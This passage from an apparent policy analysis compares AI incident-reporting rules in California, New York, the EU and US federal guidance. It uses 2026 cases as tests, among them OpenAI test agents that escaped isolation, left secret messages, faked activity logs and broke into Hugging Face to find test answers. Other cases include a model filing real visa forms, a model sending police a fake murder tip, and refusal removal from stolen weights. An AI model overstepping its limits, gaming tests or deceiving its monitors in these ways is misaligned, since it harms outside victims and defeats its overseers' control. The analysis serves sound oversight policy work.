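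| An agent tries to reach the open internet against its instructions, and a firewall stops it | Probably a control near miss |

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) puts the visa applications in the first of these groups. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. The incident did not involve anyone hacking the model or the model hacking the State Department.

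Excluding incidents that involve adversaries makes sense for learning about models, because an agent that obeys an attacker has a different fault from one that exceeds its task unprompted. The exclusion is harder to apply in the first hours after an event, when the company may not know whether there was an attacker, so a sensible company would report the event before classifying it.

The word "significant" makes the definition imprecise. The agencies tell each organisation to establish its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and they list a shared approach to severity scores as future work. Until that exists, one developer may record a blocked connection as a near miss while another treats it as routine. Officials could then learn very little from the two companies' totals about which has better control of its agents.

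The guidance is voluntary, but California could make something like it binding. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own incident rules if it is meant to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document, and it violates California law if it breaks that document's requirements. The October guidance probably would not qualify, because a company can ignore it without consequence, but a finished version of Michael's process might.

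### The rules side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Harm needed | Near misses | Internal use | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Injury, death or catastrophe, except for deception | Only some cases of deception | Covered | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
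| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | One death or other serious harm; a serious cyber breach under the Code | Only as background to a serious incident | Covered where the Act applies to the model | 2 to 15 days from awareness under the Code | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
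| White House demand | Any "incident" involving a company's model | None stated | Not mentioned | Covered in practice | "Immediately" | The task force, until Michael's process exists |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incident | None | Defined separately | Covered | No binding deadline | The three agencies |

Legally binding regimes cover fewer harmless events than non-binding ones do. A legislature that can fine a company for failing to report has to tell it fairly precisely what to report, and deaths and financial losses are easier to define than worrying behavior by an AI agent. Non-binding guidance can use vaguer words like "significant" because nobody will end up in court over them.

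### What each choice is for

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers who want to harmonise cyber reporting rules should tie them to the public purposes the reports serve. Differences in purpose also explain much of the disagreement in the table, because a rule designed for emergencies looks very different from one designed to help officials learn.

An emergency official needs to know quickly that something dangerous is happening, but doesn't need to know the cause. A report for this purpose is best kept short, due within hours and sent to someone who can be reached at night. Cal OES is a suitable recipient because it coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes. But developers have 15 days to report to it, which is too long in an emergency, and the 24-hour notice doesn't have to go to Cal OES.

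Officials who want to learn how models fail need reports of many events, including harmless ones, with enough technical detail to compare them. Speed matters less. Requiring an injury before an incident must be reported is close to useless for this purpose, because the same fault in an agent may cause a disaster or nothing at all, depending on which website it reached. The visa applications did little damage because the State Department didn't process them, but the model's behaviour would have been identical if it had.

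Clear thresholds matter much more if the purpose of reporting is to hold companies to account, because a company should be able to tell in advance whether failing to report an incident would break the law. A threshold of more than 50 deaths is clear enough for this, unlike "materially increased catastrophic risk."

A rule limited to released products would miss any incident that occurs while developers use new models internally. California's definition covers internal use, and the reporting form has a line for it, but in most cases an incident counts only if someone is hurt. A model that misbehaves on a company's own servers seldom injures anyone, so covering internal use achieves much less in California than it would under the federal definition of a control incident.

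Who receives a report affects what happens next. The AI Office already holds the developer's risk assessment and can compare it with the incident. New York's financial regulator has experience supervising companies that are reluctant to share bad news. The three federal agencies have much stronger technical skills than either state office, and the NSA can look for links to foreign hackers. A reporting process designed in the Pentagon could also draw on classified intelligence, but some companies may hesitate to describe their models' failures to a department that buys those models and has threatened the industry with export controls.

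### Too few reports or too many

Governments limit which incidents developers must report because someone has to read the reports. If developers had to report every odd action by an agent, the few important reports could get lost among thousands of trivial ones. But a rule that covers only incidents causing serious harm will miss most of the warnings.

Suppose developers notice 2,000 unusual events in a year, and ten of them deserve an official's attention. Officials might receive a report on only one of those ten, and nothing else, if the rule requires an injury, whereas a rule that covers all near misses would give them all ten along with 1,990 others.

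Reading 2,000 reports at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or about 60% of one person's working year. Investigating each one for a full day would take 16,000 hours, a year's work for nine or ten people. The EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in August, and Cal OES also has to respond to fires. The burden therefore depends far more on what officials do with each report than on how many arrive. A government could handle short near-miss reports as long as it investigated only a few of them.

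The number of events could be much larger than 2,000. Anthropic's monitoring flagged Mythos 5.1 for circumventing restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked, but at a rate just below that, 100 million outputs would include almost 10,000 cases. No official should read those one at a time, so a developer could group them by cause and send a monthly summary, with a full report on any case that got past the last safeguard or affected an outsider.

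None of the five regimes quite does this. The EU comes closest with its graded deadlines, but its lowest grade is still serious harm. The federal guidance covers less serious events but isn't binding. With a shared severity scale, a company could report the same event to Brussels, Sacramento and Washington under the same label, and each government could decide the lowest level it wanted reported.

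Over-reporting is also easier to fix than under-reporting, because the recipient can see it and raise the threshold. When too few reports arrive, officials can't easily tell whether there were few incidents or the definition was too narrow. Several governments already required incident reports, but according to GovAI, the public has learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. That suggests the current thresholds tend to miss events.

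### The time before discovery

All the deadlines in these laws start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of something. They limit how long a company can keep an incident to itself, but they don't limit how long it can fail to notice one. The delay that matters to a victim is the sum of the two:

total delay = time to discover + time to report

If a developer takes 70 days to discover an incident, California's 15-day deadline allows it to report as late as 85 days after the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would require a report by day 73, which shortens the total delay by only 14%. If the developer instead discovered the incident in half the time, its report would be due by day 50 even under California's deadline.

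Real delays have looked much like this. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October, as Hoefer recounts. The wait was longer for the visa application of May 2026. Anthropic told the task force that it had discovered the incidents in late September, and it contacted the State Department on 8 October, so more than four months passed before discovery and about two weeks after it. Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline, but meeting one would have brought the news forward by less than two weeks.

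The rule also discourages close monitoring. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, trigger more reporting deadlines and file more reports than one that barely monitors them. If the public or the attorney general judges safety by the number of reports, the more careful company will look worse. A developer may not deliberately avoid finding incidents, but it will have less reason to pay for better monitoring.

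Some of the rules indirectly address how developers discover incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no standard for how well they must do so. The EU Code expects signatories to check sources beyond their own records, such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems to them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend monitoring agents for unexpected activity, testing whether the monitors work and giving affected outsiders a way to report problems. That might have helped in Philadelphia, where the police had the false tip for more than two months before they knew where it came from.

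A government could also measure discovery time without setting a deadline for it. It would need the date each incident happened and the date the developer found out. SB 53 requires only the first date on its form, so Cal OES can't calculate how long discovery took or check whether the company met the 15-day deadline.

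## How the reporting rules fared in the AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could hack, using very hard practice tasks and reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to work separately on isolated computers, but they reached the internet, passed messages to one another and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents obtained some private data and several kinds of internal login credentials.

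OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **12 May:** during a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software system.
- **26 May:** an agent reaches the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this activity in late May.
- **4–8 July:** the agents' activity crashes the shared system. OpenAI opens a security incident the next day, has rebuilt the system by 8 July and resumes testing.
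- **10–12 July:** agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- **19 July:** a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI received the alert that exposed the full incident 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, and went public two days later. It had missed two earlier chances to uncover the incident. The team that saw the odd behaviour in May did not convey its significance to the leaders who handled the July crash, and those leaders treated the crash as an ordinary security problem.

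In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED also reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate case on 20 July, in which another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

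### What other developers found when they looked

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described the results at a California Assembly hearing on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, whose names closely resembled those of the tests' fictional targets. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped the tests and notified the organisations.

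A much larger search by Anthropic brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta disclosed a similar breakout during the summer. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a breakout the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

OpenAI had another incident that month. In its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

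### The visa applications and the false tip

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were odder and less technical. One involved the 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. Another began on 18 July, when Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about killings to the Philadelphia police. The model posed as someone who might know about a case and submitted a made-up tip.

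Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report that its AI model had sent them a fake murder tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Company representatives then met police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

Both websites accept forms from anyone, so neither case involved a break-in. That may help explain why the cases took so long to find. A search for models that had unexpectedly reached the internet would not necessarily flag a model that was supposed to be browsing it.

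| Incident | Began | Developer detected it | Whom the developer told | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Unauthorised internet access on 26 May; break-in from 10 July | 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; also law enforcement and EU authorities | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | Before the July log review | In reviews that began after OpenAI's disclosure | The affected organisations | Anthropic, summer 2026 |
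| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department on 8 October | Anthropic, 9 October |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Philadelphia police in early October | Anthropic and the police, 9 October |

### The breach under SB 53's first three categories

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, whether the state's portal had received any SB 53 reports. Snow did not give a number. He said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident had not met the law's threshold. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every cyber incident at an AI company.

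For three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, Snow was clearly right.

The first kind is unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but nobody was hurt, so the incident did not have to be reported as this kind, whatever else they could have reached.

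The second is a catastrophic risk that materialises. SB 53 was written partly to address AI models carrying out serious cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and the agents did almost exactly that. But they did far too little damage to qualify, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests losses near the law's billion-dollar threshold.

The third category is loss of control that causes death or injury. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not classify the event until the investigation ended. In everyday English, a company that finds its agents inside another company's servers has lost control of them. But without a death or injury, this category does not apply either.

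### The fourth category and its exception for evaluations

The last category, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does not require an injury. The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law excludes deception that occurs in evaluations designed to elicit it.

There is good evidence of deception. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, investigated the breach with Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, METR's report describes agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive way to defeat monitoring by almost any definition. The agents also got around the isolation OpenAI had imposed, which was plainly a control.

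The exception is harder to interpret. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. On this reading, the breach was exempt because it happened during a test.

But the exception applies only to a test designed to bring out "this behaviour", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking skill against practice software, not deception. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Some of the behaviour also began in May during training, which is not an evaluation on either reading.

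The narrower reading of the exception seems better. It still protects a developer that deliberately tests whether a model will lie to it, which the state should want developers to do. The wider reading would exempt some of the riskiest work a developer does, because tests of dangerous abilities often involve a very capable model with its safeguards turned down.

The remaining question is whether the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot", so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the risk did not change. Lindsay offered partial support for that argument at the hearing. He said that the breach depended on three unusual conditions that do not exist when customers use OpenAI's models: an improvised way for agents to communicate, an unusually persistent internal model, and tests with reduced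 safeguards. A lawyer could add that the agents were trying to get test answers and that OpenAI has since deactivated the main model.

This reply is weaker than it sounds because SB 53 covers internal use and all three conditions arose inside a frontier developer. But the law gives no measure of "materially increased", so a reasonable official could decide either way.

In her exchange with Snow about the threshold, Bauer-Kahan listed the requirements as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. She did not mention the fourth category, deception, and Snow did not add it. Cal OES may have considered it privately. By December, Bauer-Kahan was more cautious. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), which introduces her bill AB 1, calls it unclear whether the breach or any of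 the year's other incidents met the threshold. That is a fairer description of the law than saying that none of them did.

If the fourth category applied, the deadline for OpenAI's report to Cal OES depended on when the company discovered the incident. If it did so on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. If discovery counts from late May, when an internal team first saw some of the behaviour, the report was due in June, though there was much less evidence of catastrophic risk then. The outside investigators could not determine what OpenAI knew in May because the company limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

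If the category already covers a breach like this one, California could enforce its existing law. Otherwise, the legislature has to change the law.

The other incidents are easier to classify. In Anthropic's summer cases, the models were wrongly told that they were in a simulation, and there is no sign that they tried to deceive Anthropic. The Haiku model deceived the police, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. The law also applies only to incidents involving frontier models, and Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's summer cases was not a frontier model.

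### OpenAI's notification in Europe

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI. The EU's rules fit the event much better than California's because they require developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for such breaches would have fallen on 25 July, ten days before the latest plausible deadline in California.

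It is less certain that EU law obliged OpenAI to send the notification. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part. They reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A cautious company would have notified the authorities for that reason alone.

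Europe therefore had an official channel for reporting the breach, while California relied on OpenAI to disclose it voluntarily on its blog. But a notification doesn't guarantee that anyone else learns from it. GovAI points out that the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

### How the incidents came to light

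The table counts 12 incidents from 2026 by how the public first learned of them. It treats the 20 visa applications as one incident and includes the hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people.

| Route | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report to a government | None | 0 |
| Victim | Hugging Face breach | 1 |
| Press | Hijacked German website | 1 |
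| Government tester | UK AISI's hacking test | 1 |
| Developer's voluntary disclosure | OpenAI's GitHub post and September incident; Anthropic's four break-ins, visa applications and false tip; Meta's breakout | 9 |

The list is incomplete. California's government refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. GovAI credits independent researchers with exposing some of the cases it considered.

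The first row would almost certainly show zero even if every developer had filed its mandatory reports on time, because those reports are confidential. A better test is whether the law required a report at all. Snow told the hearing that the summer's incidents had become known through voluntary public disclosure and "not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". California's law clearly failed to cover them, at least on Cal OES's own reading of it.

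Publicity also prompted another developer to check its own systems. After Hugging Face announced its breach and OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic searched its logs for the same problem and found it. If OpenAI had only reported the incident confidentially to Cal OES, Anthropic might not have known to look. A government could warn other developers without naming the company, but SB 53 does not require Cal OES to do that.

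Voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face incident, but the public learned about the German website from Reuters. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had not announced any containment failures. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies had none, missed them or kept quiet.

Outsiders also can't tell how many reports California has received. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, and Cal OES's anonymised annual reports don't begin until 2027. A developer may have reported an event nobody else has heard of, or the portal may have received no reports. Developers may also have sent notifications to European authorities that neither side has made public.

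### Near misses and failures during testing

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting rules be extended to cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a similarly broad working definition of an incident as an event that caused, or could have caused, real-world harm. It lists uses for such reports, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate losses.

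According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the internet on 26 May from an environment that should have kept it offline. The event is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company, so a near-miss rule would have covered it. If OpenAI had recognized the problem promptly, a 15-day deadline would have required a report to Cal OES by about 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

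One objection is that OpenAI would not have filed the report, because its security leaders did not understand what was happening in May, and a legal duty can't make people report what they have not understood. But a specific duty would have given the team that did notice a reason to tell the company's lawyers, who would have asked what it meant. The rule would work best if it named plain facts that an engineer can recognise without assessing catastrophic risk, such as a model gaining network access that its developer had blocked.

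A more serious problem is that Cal OES had limited means to act on the report. In August it was still writing procedures for handling AI incidents, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. It could have asked OpenAI questions and suggested that other developers check their logs. Either step might have helped, but a report in June would not necessarily have prevented the attack in July.

The summer's incidents also give less reason to worry that near-miss reports would overwhelm the recipient, because events worth reporting were rare. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four cases. A broader search would find more, as the October disclosures showed, but a small team should be able to handle the reports if the rule covered only cases in which a model crossed a network boundary or affected an outsider.

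### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after its disclosure, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The company also wants stronger security requirements throughout development.

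The monitoring duty is the most valuable part of the request, because slow detection caused most of the delay in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases. But OpenAI would define a serious incident narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
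| Unauthorised internet access, 26 May | Probably not covered | Doubtful; no known third party affected | Covered as a near miss |
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Visa applications | Not covered | Not covered; the form was public | Probably covered |
| False murder tip | Not covered | Not covered; the form was public | Probably covered |

OpenAI's wording covers the incident that had just embarrassed the company, but not most of the others. It might also exclude the hijacked German website, because someone can take over a public site without obtaining anything confidential. The word "could" broadens the wording slightly, since it suggests that a failed attempt might count.

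*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who says OpenAI's request for regulation might help it keep its lead by creating obstacles for competitors. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards take substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing power, which a smaller developer would find harder to provide.

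That objection is fair for expensive security and monitoring requirements but much weaker for incident reports, which cost little to write once a company has investigated. SB 53 also applies only to companies that train models above a very high computing threshold. The legislature could widen the definition of an incident for all of these companies and require the most expensive monitoring only from the largest. OpenAI's motives matter less than the wording of its proposal, because a self-interested proposal can still identify a real gap.

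### California's November report

Governor Newsom's administration accepted that the law needed improvement. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, asked officials for recommendations within two months, including on whether to extend the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The administration would have had little reason to ask if it thought the existing definition clearly covered these incidents, though the order doesn't say that they are excluded.

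The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its proposals include wider incident reporting, independently verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

A shutdown power would let officials act on an urgent report, but it would also discourage companies from sending one. A developer that expects a report to lead to an order to switch off its most valuable model will interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as it legally can. In July, OpenAI began stopping the tests itself on the day of the alert, before any official could have ordered it to. The state would need the power mainly for companies that refused to act, which are also the least likely to report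 promptly. Clear, factual triggers would reduce the problem by leaving companies less room to interpret the rules in their own favor.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his previous bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ro Khanna, a member of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government should regulate AI rather than the states. Federal regulation would avoid conflicting state rules, but the White House's incident process was unfinished in December, so waiting for it would have left the gap open.

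### AB 1's shorter deadlines

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. According to her summary, the bill would extend incident reporting to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report to the government, instead of 15 days, and one hour to tell an authority if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and the largest developers would have state-assigned evaluators working inside the company. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

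AB 1 would also change who counts as a large developer, replacing SB 53's revenue test with a threshold of more than $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development. A well-funded company with no product to sell could therefore face the strictest rules, which makes sense now that so many incidents have happened before release.

OpenAI showed that a company can meet a 24-hour deadline. It connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and published a statement the next day. Anthropic took longer over the visa applications, but the new deadline would have saved only a week or two.

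A 24-hour report would contain guesses, as companies may object, but it could still be useful. On the first day, Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had been in its servers and whom to call, not a full explanation. Companies may also object that writing the report would distract engineers from containing the problem, but that is a better argument for a short form than for a longer deadline, and the one-hour notice could be a phone call. California could follow the EU by asking for a brief first notice and requiring later updates, which are currently optional under SB 53.

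The one-hour rule would probably not have applied to any of the developers' incidents counted above, because the developers described no imminent threat to life in their public accounts. The rule is meant for worse events, such as an agent interfering with a hospital or a water system. An hour is reasonable for such events if the authority receiving the call has someone on duty who knows what to do next.

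### Agents and open models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that wider definitions and shorter deadlines would still leave out incidents that no frontier developer can see. They are responding to New York's RAISE Act, but their criticism also applies to SB 53.

A computing threshold selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that an agent's risk depends more on how independently it works, where people use it and what tools it controls. They point out that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. Half of the agents people had downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. The Philadelphia case offers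 some support for their view, because a small model given only a web browser and a vague instruction sent the police a false tip.

Open models create a separate problem because anyone can run them privately once the weights are published, which leaves the developer with no logs to search. A company that runs its own model can search its logs, as Anthropic did. A cybersecurity programme leader at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom the chair introduced as Nate Gleason, told the August hearing that the incidents under discussion had all involved closed models whose developers could act to prevent a repeat.

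In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Had this been a real attack, an open-model developer could not have detected it from its own records.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the companies that train models to those that build agents with them and those that deploy the agents. They also call for common standards for incident reports and for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, because the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

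The difficulty is the number of organisations this would cover. A few frontier developers can hire staff to handle reports, but a dental practice using an AI booking agent can't reasonably investigate why the agent sent a strange email. It may not even know which model the agent uses. A legal duty on every such business would be hard to enforce and would probably produce many poor reports.

A more practical version would require reports from companies that sell agents to many customers and make voluntary reporting easy for everyone else. California already accepts reports from the public through the same portal that developers use. It could ask victims and agent operators for a few basic facts, such as what the agent did, when, and which company supplied it. Hugging Face detected the July attack before the company whose models were responsible, so officials who relied only on developers'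 reports would have learned about it late.

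## Reporting stolen model weights and other security breaches

Most rules on reporting security breaches are meant to protect customers, investors or essential services, so they may not require a developer to report the theft of a model if the thief copied it and touched nothing else.

### What an intruder can take

An intruder may want a developer's algorithmic secrets as well as its weights. These are the methods behind its models, such as ways of preparing data or training more efficiently. A method that halves the computation needed for training can be as useful to a rival as twice as many chips. Such methods are also much easier to carry away than weights, because a description may fit on one page or in an employee's memory.

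Customer data includes account details, uploaded documents and conversations with the model. A breach of this data mainly harms customers, and existing law deals with it better than with other kinds of breach.

Insiders can take any of these things. The EU Code of Practice, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes among "insider threats" disgruntled staff, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, models that copy out their own weights, and accidental leaks. Leaks can be hard to tell from whistleblowing. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The three dispute OpenAI's account, according to the Associated Press. SB 53 protects employees who take certain serious concerns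 to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients.

Companies can distill a rival's model without permission by querying it en masse, which requires no break-in. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had been doing this to American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions. That averages roughly a thousand tokens per interaction, so a single exchange can look like ordinary use. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that developers have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

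### Why stolen weights concern a government

A company can't cancel copied model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown requests did not get them back.

Many of a developer's safeguards also stop working when a model's weights are stolen, because filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers and the thief runs the model elsewhere. Training builds some refusals into the weights, but a thief can train them out. In 2023, researchers led by Simon Lermen spent less than $200 removing most refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model.

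Restricting the release of Mythos 5.1 does not protect it against weight theft either. It has the same weights as the public model, Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone who stole Fable 5.1's weights would also have Mythos 5.1.

Running a frontier model takes a good deal of hardware, though far less than training it. That might stop an amateur but not a foreign intelligence service, so officials want to know who took the weights as well as which ones. The developer still has its own copy, so if it reports the theft, government testers can use that copy to find out what the stolen model can do and to look for the software flaws that the thief will look for.

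Reporting quickly matters most while the theft is still happening. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. An intruder could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer's network limited suspicious outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days. Part of a model is much less useful than all of it, so a developer that calls for help on the third day may still prevent most of the damage.

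### A worked case

Imagine that intruders copy the weights of a released frontier model on 4 January 2027. The developer is based in San Francisco, trades on Nasdaq, sells in Europe and has signed the EU Code. It discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February. The intruders took no customer data, nobody is hurt, and the company doesn't know who they were.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | Deadline | Recipient |
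|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 6 February | EU AI Office |
| US cyber incident reporting law (CIRCIA) | Only if its final rule is in force and covers the company | 9 a.m. on 4 February | CISA |
| US securities rule | Yes, if the theft is material to investors | 10 February, if the company decides on 4 February that it is material | The public |
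| EU's NIS2 directive | Probably, if the developer counts as a cloud provider | First warning by 2 February; fuller notice by 4 February | A national cyber authority |
| US state data-breach laws | No | None | None |

Under the American rules in force in early December 2026, a privately held developer would have to report the breach only if a government contract required it.

### California and the EU Code

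Nobody is hurt, so the company has nothing to report under California's SB 53. New York's law follows SB 53's wording closely and would probably not require a report either.

SB 53 has some indirect effect on the reporting of stolen weights. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a developer claims on its website that its weights are secure, it may have to correct the claim after a theft. But it could just delete the claim without telling anyone why.

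The answer might be different if the model had copied itself out of its developer's systems. SB 53 counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. A lawyer could argue that a stolen frontier model is worth that much, but opposing counsel would reply that the developer still has its copy and so has not lost $1 billion in property.

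The EU Code fits the theft much better, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies to exfiltration of weights. The Code defines exfiltration to include "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, so the company doesn't have to prove that the thief took a complete copy.

The five days start when the developer becomes aware of "the involvement of their model", an awkward phrase here because it fits an attack by a model better than the theft of one. The reference to exfiltration makes it clear enough that the deadline is meant to cover theft, and a company that relied on the phrase to delay its report would be taking a risk.

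The European Commission published a template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

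A developer that hasn't signed the Code could more easily argue that it doesn't have to report stolen weights. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so officials would have to show that the theft was serious harm to property.

### CIRCIA

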